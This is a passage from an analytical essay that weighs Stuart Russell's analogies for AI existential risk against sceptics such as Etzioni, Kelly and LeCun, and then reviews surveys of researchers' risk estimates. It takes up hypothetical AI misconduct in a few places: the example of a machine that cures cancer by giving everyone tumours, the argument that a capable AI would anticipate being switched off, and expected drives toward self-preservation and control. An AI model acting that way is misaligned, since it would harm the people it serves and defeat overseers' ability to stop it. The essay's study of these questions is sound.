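In 2016 Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle how far off superintelligence was with a survey. At his request AAAI, a society of AI researchers, asked 193 of its fellows when they thought superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would arrive. Eighty replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded, in a September article reproduced in Woord's *Read Aloud the Text Content*, that for 92.5 percent of the fellows superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

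Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when they expected superintelligence, not whether they saw it as a threat, and had inferred from their answers that they weren't worried. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's method counted him as unworried, although he was one of the best-known people worried about the risk. Russell and Dafoe noted that the same answers could have been reported under the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also argued that if a catastrophe more than 25 years away were no concern, people could ignore climate change too.

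Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about the survey, but Etzioni's article was more moderate than its headline. He listed "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI, and objected to predictions that it was near. Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had made no such prediction. Apart from these misreadings, the two sides disagree mainly about whether a risk decades away deserves work now, which is the question Russell's asteroid analogy was meant to answer. Etzioni's response, dated November 2, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. Neither side had any data on the risk itself, only on researchers' opinions of it.

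### The nuclear engineers

Etzioni ended his article with a different complaint, that gloomy predictions often "fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, went further in an exchange with Elon Musk, saying that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of the sick.

Dafoe and Russell called this reasoning nonsense. Engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity, and those benefits are no reason to stop studying meltdowns. In 2019 Russell asked whether nuclear safety engineers were "against electricity". He used the same comparison against Etzioni's suggestion that Musk and Hawking were Luddites, since nobody calls an engineer a Luddite for wanting to control a fission reaction. He used it again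 in September 2023, when he told an audience that it was not "anti-physics" to say what could go wrong in a nuclear plant (Fortune, 2023). He added that even sandwiches were more heavily regulated than AI.

The engineers stand for people who warn about AI, the meltdown for loss of control, and the electricity for cures and safer roads. The analogy seems to me hard to improve on as an answer to Zuckerberg, because it separates being aware of a danger from opposing a technology, which he had treated as the same. It doesn't answer a more careful critic, who accepts that reactors can melt down but sees no comparable danger in AI. Nuclear engineers and their employers agree that meltdowns can happen, but AI researchers have no such agreement about loss of control.

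Russell also replies directly to the point about benefits. He says the prospect of benefits causes the danger, because without that prospect nobody would put money and effort into AI and human-level AI would never arrive. He adds that there will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks.

The part about causes is persuasive, provided that "benefits" includes profit and military advantage. It also makes the optimist's position harder to defend, because someone who expects enormous benefits should expect more investment in AI, and therefore powerful AI sooner. In the worked example above, a large promise raises the first probability in the three-part product. It doesn't affect the chance of losing control, except perhaps by encouraging people to hurry.

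The claim that there will be no benefits without safety is too strong, because AI could cure many diseases before anything went wrong. Russell supports the claim with the history of nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, several European countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before Chernobyl. But reactors kept producing electricity throughout, so nuclear power still provided benefits, though smaller ones than it could have.

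An optimist could also draw the opposite lesson from Three Mile Island, that the alarm did more damage than the accident. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened people away from a source of power that might have replaced a lot of coal. Etzioni and Zuckerberg feared something similar for AI. Russell can answer that the alarm followed the accident, and that engineers who had prevented the accident would have prevented the alarm too. For a catastrophe that nobody survives, he doesn't need historical evidence for his claim, because the catastrophe would end all later benefits regardless of public reaction.

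Russell's most vivid example is of an AI that carries out a beneficial request in a way that harms the people it was meant to help. In a passage from *Human Compatible* that Fortson quotes, people ask a general AI to cure cancer. Within hours it has read the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

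Brooks doubts that such a machine could exist, because he thinks a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replies that the machine might understand perfectly well that people objected to the tumours, but would have no reason to care if nobody had included human health in its goals. That answers Brooks as Russell quotes him, but it leaves open whether engineers would ever build a system that understood what people want so well but gave it little weight.

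### The chimpanzee

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. If he is right, there is no reason to fear machines that are "smarter than humans". Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and that it makes little sense to ask whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is more intelligent than Google's search engine.

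He then applies Kelly's reasoning to chimpanzees. They probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for strings of digits, and memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's argument, it would therefore be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. By analogy, machines could have humans at their mercy without being better at everything.

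I can't find a good reply to this on Kelly's behalf. But the analogy leaves out how the stronger party came to exist. People will design AI, choose its aims and test it before release, well or badly, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans. The analogy also doesn't identify the abilities that matter. Humans owe their position to language, tools and cooperation in large groups as well as to individual brains, and an AI could surpass people on many tests without having whatever gives one group power over another.

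Russell recognises a limit to this analogy too. Fortson suggested to him that vastly superior machines were unlikely to go on working happily for people, who would be in the position of gorillas. Russell thought it was a mistake to assume that machines would treat humans as humans have treated other species, and he believed that the right design could prevent it. He uses the apes to illustrate how much is at stake, but thinks the outcome depends on the engineering.

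### The off switch and the address

Two smaller analogies deal with the hope that a dangerous machine will be easy to stop, or that it won't be dangerous in the first place. The most common response Russell hears from AI researchers is that people can always switch it off. He says this is like proposing to beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. That would work, but it is hard to do because the opponent has foreseen the move. But in Go both players take turns under fixed rules, while a machine in a data centre starts with only the actions people have made available to it, and its owners can decide how many to allow. The analogy is strongest for a system that already has wide access to the outside world.

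Other people hope that a sufficiently intelligent system will work out the right goals for itself. Russell's counterexample is a self-driving car. Improving its driving won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Skill at reaching a destination is separate from the choice of destination, a point that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Russell claims only that more or less any combination of intelligence and goals is possible in principle. This leaves open how often a capable general-purpose system would have the wrong goals.

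### The aliens' email and the bus

Two further images criticise the general lack of preparation rather than answer a particular remark. In the story from *Human Compatible* that Henshall retells in *Time*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of office." The aliens represent AI systems, and the reply represents the field's failure to ask what happens if it succeeds.

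The alien story is a better analogy than the asteroid in one respect, because the arrival date is vague and people would still think it mad to ignore the message, but in other respects it is less like the real case. Aliens would arrive whatever people did, with aims of their own, and would presumably be hard to redesign, whereas AI will arrive only if people build it. In Henshall's words, Russell himself "spent the first half of his career" hastening its arrival.

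Russell revised the ending in 2023, after more than 30,000 people, including him, had signed that March's pause letter. He told Henshall that humanity had "returned to the office". He had become more pessimistic about the technology because he now thought general-purpose AI would probably come before anyone knew how to make it safe, but governments were at last listening. In August 2026, Air Mail counted both Donald Trump and Xi Jinping among the people who had heard his warnings, though Trump has dismissed the idea as a hoax.

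Russell's bus analogy comes from his interview with Fortson. Russell was preparing a new edition of his textbook, the standard one in the field, in which he would admit that he and his co-author had "got it all wrong". "We're sort of in a bus," he said, and it was going fast with no plans to stop. When Fortson asked where it was going, Russell answered, "Off the cliff."

The bus analogy is a fair enough description of how the industry behaved in 2019, but it is the weakest argument of the set because it assumes that the bus is heading for a cliff. Huang and LeCun think that there is no cliff on this road, or that the driver will steer round it. A bus also has one driver, who can brake for everybody, whereas several companies and countries are building AI and each can decide only for itself. Rather than stop the bus, Russell wanted to turn it round by building machines whose only goal is to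 help people and which have to keep finding out what that means.

### Whether the analogies show a large risk

Engineers can calculate how much heat a reactor's fuel gives off after a shutdown and the temperature at which it will melt, and they can compare their estimates with past accidents. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from a series of observations, and the energy of its impact from its mass and speed. Nobody has an equation for the probability that a given AI system will escape human control. There has also been no such catastrophe to learn from, and if one happened, it might be too late to use what it taught us.

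Russell's asteroid and reactor analogies make AI seem dangerous by comparing it to things whose danger is well understood. His case for the danger of AI itself rests on an argument about design rather than on physics. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that people can't write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere, and the harm grows with the machine's ability. He offers social media as an early example, claiming that algorithms built to maximise clicks have learned to manipulate their users. Readers who find this argument convincing should worry because of it, but the analogies shouldn't add anything to their estimate of the risk.

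Even so, the analogies can change a person's estimate a good deal. Someone who has read the AI100 panel's report might think powerful AI is only 5 percent likely ever to exist. If they put the other two probabilities at 10 percent each, as in the earlier worked example, their total risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0005. If Russell then persuades them that "impossible" was a poor argument, and they raise the 5 percent to 80 percent, the total becomes 0.008. That is sixteen times higher, although they have learned nothing new about whether machines would escape control. The total would still be very small if they had thought the other two probabilities were tiny.

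Russell claims less than his imagery suggests. He calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable". The Slate Star Codex reviewer reads him as defending quite a weak proposition, that AI will become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing and that maybe someone should worry about this. The analogies are enough to support that proposition, but not Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent within ten years or any other particular number.

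### "Impossible" and "too far off" in 2026

AI100's third panel reported on November 10, 2026. The first panel had found no general-purpose AI. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the third panel's chair, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, as saying that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings, including that AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. The panel also found that risks that once looked like pure science fiction are now emerging, and that even five years ago few people had predicted where AI would be today.

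None of this strictly refutes the first panel, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence or a race of superhuman robots, but it removes any plausibility from the claim that they are impossible. In 2016 a researcher could list many mental tasks that no machine could do. That list is now much shorter, and nobody has found a point at which it must stop shrinking.

The "too far off" argument has fared nearly as badly. Part of Etzioni's evidence in 2016 was that the best programs could not score above 60 percent on science tests for thirteen-year-olds. Today's systems help produce new mathematics. The AAAI fellows were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, and most of them may yet be right that it would take more than 25. But those 25 years end in March 2041, a little over fourteen years from now, which no longer looks too far off to worry about.

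The worriers also misjudged the pace. In 2019 Russell expected superintelligent machines within his children's lifetime, which Fortson took to mean the next 70 or 80 years. In his alien analogy, the aliens were due in 30 to 50 years. Russell said he was probably wrong about the date, and the asteroid argument was meant to hold even if he was, because someone who starts preparing early loses little if the asteroid comes late and gains a great deal if it comes early.

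There is still a case that human-level AI is far off. The third panel thinks that scaling, building AI with ever more data and computing power, is running short of good new data and that computing for the largest models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. LeCun also puts human-level AI "quite a while" away. But few sceptics now expect it to take centuries, as one fellow in Etzioni's survey guessed it would. Anyone who dismisses the risk because human-level AI is far off has to name what is still missing and explain why it will take longer to find than a way to control AI.

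Fast progress supports only part of Russell's case. It makes powerful AI more likely and brings it closer, but it doesn't weaken the argument of a sceptic who always expected powerful machines and thinks they can be controlled.

### Does one person both promise and dismiss?

The charge of inconsistency is fair only if the same person both promised great benefits from AI and dismissed its risks, at about the same time and referring to a similar level of AI. If one researcher made the promise and another dismissed the risk, "AI researchers" haven't contradicted themselves. Someone can be confident that a narrow program will reduce car accidents without implying anything about machines that could outwit humanity.

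| Speaker | The promise | The dismissal | About the same level of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 panel, 2016 | Safer driving, better schooling, longer lives | Superhuman robots are probably impossible | Mostly not |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Fewer medical errors and car accidents | Superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | No |
| Zuckerberg | Safer cars, better diagnosis | None in the remark Russell quotes | Can't be tested |
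| Ng | None in the remark Russell quotes | Like overpopulation on Mars | Can't be tested |
| Kelly | None in the remark Russell quotes | "Smarter than humans" means nothing | Can't be tested |
| LeCun, 2026 | Help in curing diseases, assistants cleverer than scientists | Not worried "at all" | Yes |

The AI100 panel stated the promise and the dismissal in the same paragraph, but it expected the benefits to come from specialised systems. In a summary of the report, AI100 refers to "targeted applications" such as self-driving cars, diagnostics and physical help for the elderly. The panel was pessimistic about capability and unworried about superintelligence, a consistent position that Jordan holds today. This defence is harder to sustain for a passage about the period beyond 2030, where the panel called AI a "radically different mechanism for wealth creation" and said that everyone might be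 entitled to a share of its "treasures", without saying what sort of AI would produce them.

The 2026 panel has different members from the 2016 panel and takes emerging risks seriously. Combining the 2016 panel's dismissal of risk with the 2026 panel's claims about transformed sciences would therefore attribute to AI100 an inconsistency found in none of its panels. Peter Norvig's case shows how little we can infer about anyone's current views from the 2016 categories. He co-wrote the textbook with Russell, was one of the fellows who signed their answers to Etzioni's survey, and is a member of the new panel.

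Etzioni passes the test easily. In Romano's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*, he describes self-driving cars that reserve their passage through a junction so that nobody has to wait, and remarks that this is "not human-level intelligence". He told Inverse that later versions of his institute's search engine for scientific papers would save lives by helping doctors avoid mistakes. In Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he calls such tools "narrow savants that can do one thing super well". He promised a lot from narrow AI and saw no imminent danger from another kind, which he thought was a long way off.

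But a position that was consistent in 2016 can still need revising later. Etzioni later proposed a list of warning signs that general AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and machines that formulate their own learning problems. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Etzioni gave himself a way to find out if he was wrong about when general AI would arrive, which most people on either side haven't done, and anyone who shares his reasons for calm has reason to check the list.

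Russell's quotations don't show that Ng and Kelly are inconsistent, because he reports their reasons for not worrying but none of the benefits they expect from AI. Zuckerberg does promise benefits, in cars and diagnosis, but his remark accuses critics and doesn't estimate the risk.

In his summary, Russell treats "the 'skeptics'" as one group, which he says has failed to explain why superintelligent systems will stay under human control and has not tried to explain why they will never exist. This makes the inconsistent researcher a composite of people with different views. The AI100 panel thought superintelligence probably impossible, Ng thought it too remote to matter, and Kelly thought the idea had no meaning. One person could hardly hold all three views, since a meaningless idea can't describe something impossible or remote. Nor does each of them need to answer every question; someone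 who thinks the machines will never exist, for example, needn't explain how people would control them.

The press sorts people in a similar way. Fortune (2026) divided the loudest voices in AI into those who praise it as world-changing and those who urge restraint, and put Russell firmly in the second group. Yet Russell told the United States Senate that AI's potential to amplify the benefits of civilisation motivated him (Russell 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). Etzioni doesn't fit into one camp either, since he has counted the risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns. Russell closes his chapter by quoting the view that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the preliminary work and nobody to panic. The Slate Star Codex reviewer reproduces this quotation.

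The charge of inconsistency fits LeCun much better than it fits the people Russell was answering in 2019. In a single conversation in 2026, LeCun spoke of his hopes for cures and of brilliant, obedient AI research assistants. The charge fits Huang nearly as well, although he made his promise about disease and his "0%" estimate a year apart, and the estimate covers only the years to 2030. Neither man can say that his promises concern narrow tools while other people's fears concern something else, so both have to argue that very capable machines will stay under control.

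## What surveys of AI researchers found

Huang and LeCun may not be typical of their field. Critics who say that "AI researchers" promise wonders and deny the danger are making a claim about the whole profession. Surveys can test that claim by measuring how many researchers are hopeful about AI and also take extreme risk seriously.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, because it asked researchers how likely various outcomes were, including extinction. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) sorted AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked for each researcher's greatest worry. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey, looked for the beliefs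 behind the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent forecasts, from a standing panel of experts.

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% | How likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines come to outdo people at every task? | Median 5% |
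| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 AI scientists | 8% | How large are AI's risks and benefits? | 40.9% see both as high, 20.6% are mainly positive |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | About 4% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% name existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 AI experts | 10% | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
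| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Standing panel | How likely is AI to cause the deaths of over 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100? | Median 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow |

### Hope and fear in the same answer

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will one day exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. A respondent who thought AI would probably go well could therefore still assign some probability to a bad outcome.

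Many did. Good outcomes were more likely than bad ones in the answers of 68.3 percent of respondents, and 48.4 percent of these net optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among all respondents, 57.8 percent gave it at least that much. Together, these figures show how common each combination was:

| | At least 5% on an extremely bad outcome | Less than 5% |
|---|---|---|
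| **Good outcomes more likely than bad** | 33% of respondents | 35% |
| **Good outcomes not more likely** | 25% | 7% |

Hopeful researchers therefore split almost evenly. Only the 35 percent in the top right could hold the combination that Russell criticises, and most of them may not. A hopeful researcher who puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2 percent is in that group, even though that is two hundred times the earlier threshold of 1 in 10,000.

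The answers also varied widely. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25 percent. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 58.6 percent also gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

A probability alone doesn't show whether a person thinks the risk deserves effort, but some other questions give a better indication. Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49 percent in 2016. The definition of safety research was broad, though, and included work on making algorithms easier to interpret as well as on existential risk.

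Another group read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable machine would do what people had literally asked for, even if they wanted something else. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Their view was close to the one Russell attributed to Ng, except that they took the problem seriously.

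Grace and colleagues also asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. About 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 57.8 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, at least roughly an eighth of researchers must hold both views. Such a researcher might tell a journalist that the public's fears are muddled, and a reader who saw only that remark would think the researcher dismissed the risk.

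The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5 percent in 2016 and 2022. The mean fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, so the most worried answers became less common in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. Its results were still unpublished in late March 2026, according to comments on *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a Manifold prediction market on the results.

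### Why a greatest worry is not a probability

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to point the other way. Of the researchers who answered, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. Asked for their biggest worry, 10.6 percent named malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse, 8.8 percent misinformation and 7.1 percent the effect on jobs, while 3.4 percent named existential risk. The team's article about the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

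That conclusion doesn't follow from the question, because people asked for a single worry tend to choose something likely or already happening. If a pollster asked homeowners for their greatest worry about their house, most would probably mention the roof, the damp or the mortgage. Few would say fire, although nearly all of them insure against it. Similarly, a researcher who sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe could easily name fake news instead, because it is nearly certain. Etzioni made a similar leap in 2016, when he inferred from researchers' forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive that they weren't worried about it.

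Grace's results show the two findings are compatible. When her team asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. If she had asked for a single greatest worry, misinformation might well have ranked above extinction in her survey too, without anyone changing their 5 percent estimate.

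Experts' worries also don't closely match their judgments of severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, compared the risks that most concerned them over the next five years with their separate ratings of each risk's severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 risks by concern but twentieth by severity.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They filed "alignment and control" under a separate heading, at 4 percent, although loss of control is the standard story of how AI could cause extinction. Three smaller headings were advanced AI (2 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1 percent). Together the five cover at most 12 percent, because the team could file one answer under as many as three headings. Some worries about malicious use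 might also count, if the respondent was thinking of engineered viruses. But the example they print for that heading comes from someone who says they are not worried about a rogue superintelligence, only about how people will use much stupider AI.

The low figure still suggests that very high estimates of extinction risk are rare among researchers, since somebody who thought extinction as likely as not would be unlikely to name misinformation as their greatest worry. It also suggests that most researchers don't think about extinction from day to day. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly treat AI as a normal technology.

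In the same survey, 51 percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). This fits Russell's charge of inconsistency, which implies that people who expect powerful machines should worry more about them. The same group was also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which is harder to reconcile with the worry, though the people who want speed may not be the ones who worry.

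### Scientists who see large risks and large benefits

Bao, Calice and Brossard used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, at 40.9 percent, perceived high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 percent were mainly positive, 28.8 percent had no clear view, 9.5 percent were sceptical, and hardly any were indifferent.

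Scientists who combined high hopes with serious concern thus outnumbered the mainly positive ones by about two to one. Among lay people, only 21.2 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, 4.4 percent were mainly positive, and the largest group (45.9 percent) had no clear view. People who work on AI seem to see both more risk and more benefit in it than the public does.

These groups reflect perceptions of AI's risks to society in general, and a scientist who worries a lot about bias and unemployment might still dismiss extinction. Bao's figures show that people are commonly both hopeful and worried about AI, but not how many of the worried are thinking of existential risk.

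### Two clusters of belief

Field's survey is small, but it comes closest to explaining why some experts are calm. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and the 111 who took part rated their agreement with nine statements. Of these, 77 percent (the abstract gives 78) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those percentages add up to 120, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

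Someone who hears others predict doom at 50 percent and thinks the real figure is 5 percent can reasonably believe both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Calling the risks overstated is therefore weak evidence that a researcher dismisses them, and Field's 77 percent is a poor measure of how many are alarmed.

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that anyone can switch them off if they misbehave. They also tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and to want general intelligence built sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they put more weight on caution. LeCun's views look much like those of the tool cluster.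 But wanting powerful AI soon is different from expecting it soon, and 42 percent of the sample thought general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. The clusters also show only tendencies, since Field counted beliefs as connected at correlations as low as 0.25.

The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the tendency to adopt instrumental subgoals, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field suggests that people who want to communicate the danger should start by explaining the basic concepts.

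The link between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about catastrophic risk could mean that experts are calm because they haven't encountered the arguments. It could equally mean that people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it, much as people who know the terminology of astrology are more likely to believe in it. Safety researchers, who made up 9 percent of the sample, may also account for much of the link. They use the terms at work, and most came from a safety fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. On a five-point scale, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

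In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace looks separately at respondents in her larger sample who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Unfamiliarity may go with less concern, but it evidently doesn't lead most researchers to dismiss the risk.

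### The forecasts of 2026

All of those surveys are old by the standards of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much newer one between May 19 and June 10, 2026, asking its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would be dead by the end. The experts answered separately for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

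| By the year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are medians, and they show how much an expert's estimate of the danger should depend on how capable they expect AI to be. Anyone who predicts that AI will outdo the best scientists within a few years but cites the 2 percent figure combines the benefits forecast for one scenario with the risk forecast for the other. Even the slow-progress figure for 2100 is far from negligible.

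Civilisation could recover from losing a tenth of humanity, so a catastrophe in the Institute's sense need not be existential, and extinction must be less likely than such a catastrophe. The Institute's definition also excludes some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship that killed few people.

The panel also has high hopes for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the panel's median expert expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". The Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in its next round, and expected the answers to be "an interesting counterpoint" to its forecasts of risk. Having both sets of answers from the same panel would let it compare each expert's hopes and fears.

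People who work on existential risk are much more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in that community gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They chose their work partly because they think the danger is large, so their estimate doesn't indicate what AI researchers in general believe.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories believe that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but they also see a real risk that its abilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. The share of employees who agree is unknown, because nobody knows how many read the statement and declined to sign.

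Researchers' views may be shifting too. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to show how far opinion has moved.

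### Who answered, and who did not

Even in Grace's survey, 85 percent of the people contacted did not take part. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the true share of researchers putting it at 5 percent or more would be about 9 percent instead of 58. Nobody thinks the bias is nearly that large, but people who fear AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it.

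AI Impacts defends the survey against the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. The team wrote to every author it could reach from the six venues, about 20,000 people, and paid respondents $50. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have known that they would be asked about extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions probably didn't put many of them off. Only 10.3 percent said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The team's strongest evidence is the 5 percent median among people who had barely thought about the subject, because a strong fear of AI can't have drawn them to the survey.

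Grace accepts that some bias remains. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their first degree in Asia also took part less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall figure. Selection could also favour optimists, because people who doubt AI's potential are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

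O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 answers, about 4 percent of those invited. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Bao's team had a response rate of 8 percent. Any case for ignoring Grace's findings because of a low response rate would apply more strongly to the 3.4 percent.

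### How the wording changes the answers

The answers also depend on how the questions are worded. Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

Besides the question about five outcomes, each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

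| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster, so disaster from that cause can't be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. No individual was inconsistent, because each person saw only one version of the question. Naming a particular cause probably made disaster easier to picture. Carlsmith's warning about failures of imagination applies to either figure, since the general wording may have led people to overlook a danger, or the specific wording may have led them to exaggerate it.

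Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) found a more drastic effect, which the journal version of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues discusses. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. The low estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers are like these graduates, they might really mean a tiny number when they say "5 percent".

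Grace thinks this is unlikely. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001 percent and wanted to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they were all clumsily trying to express tiny probabilities. And if thinking about rare events made people much less worried, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest figures, but they give slightly higher ones. Her replies make 5 percent credible as a report of what researchers believe, though they can't show that the belief is accurate.

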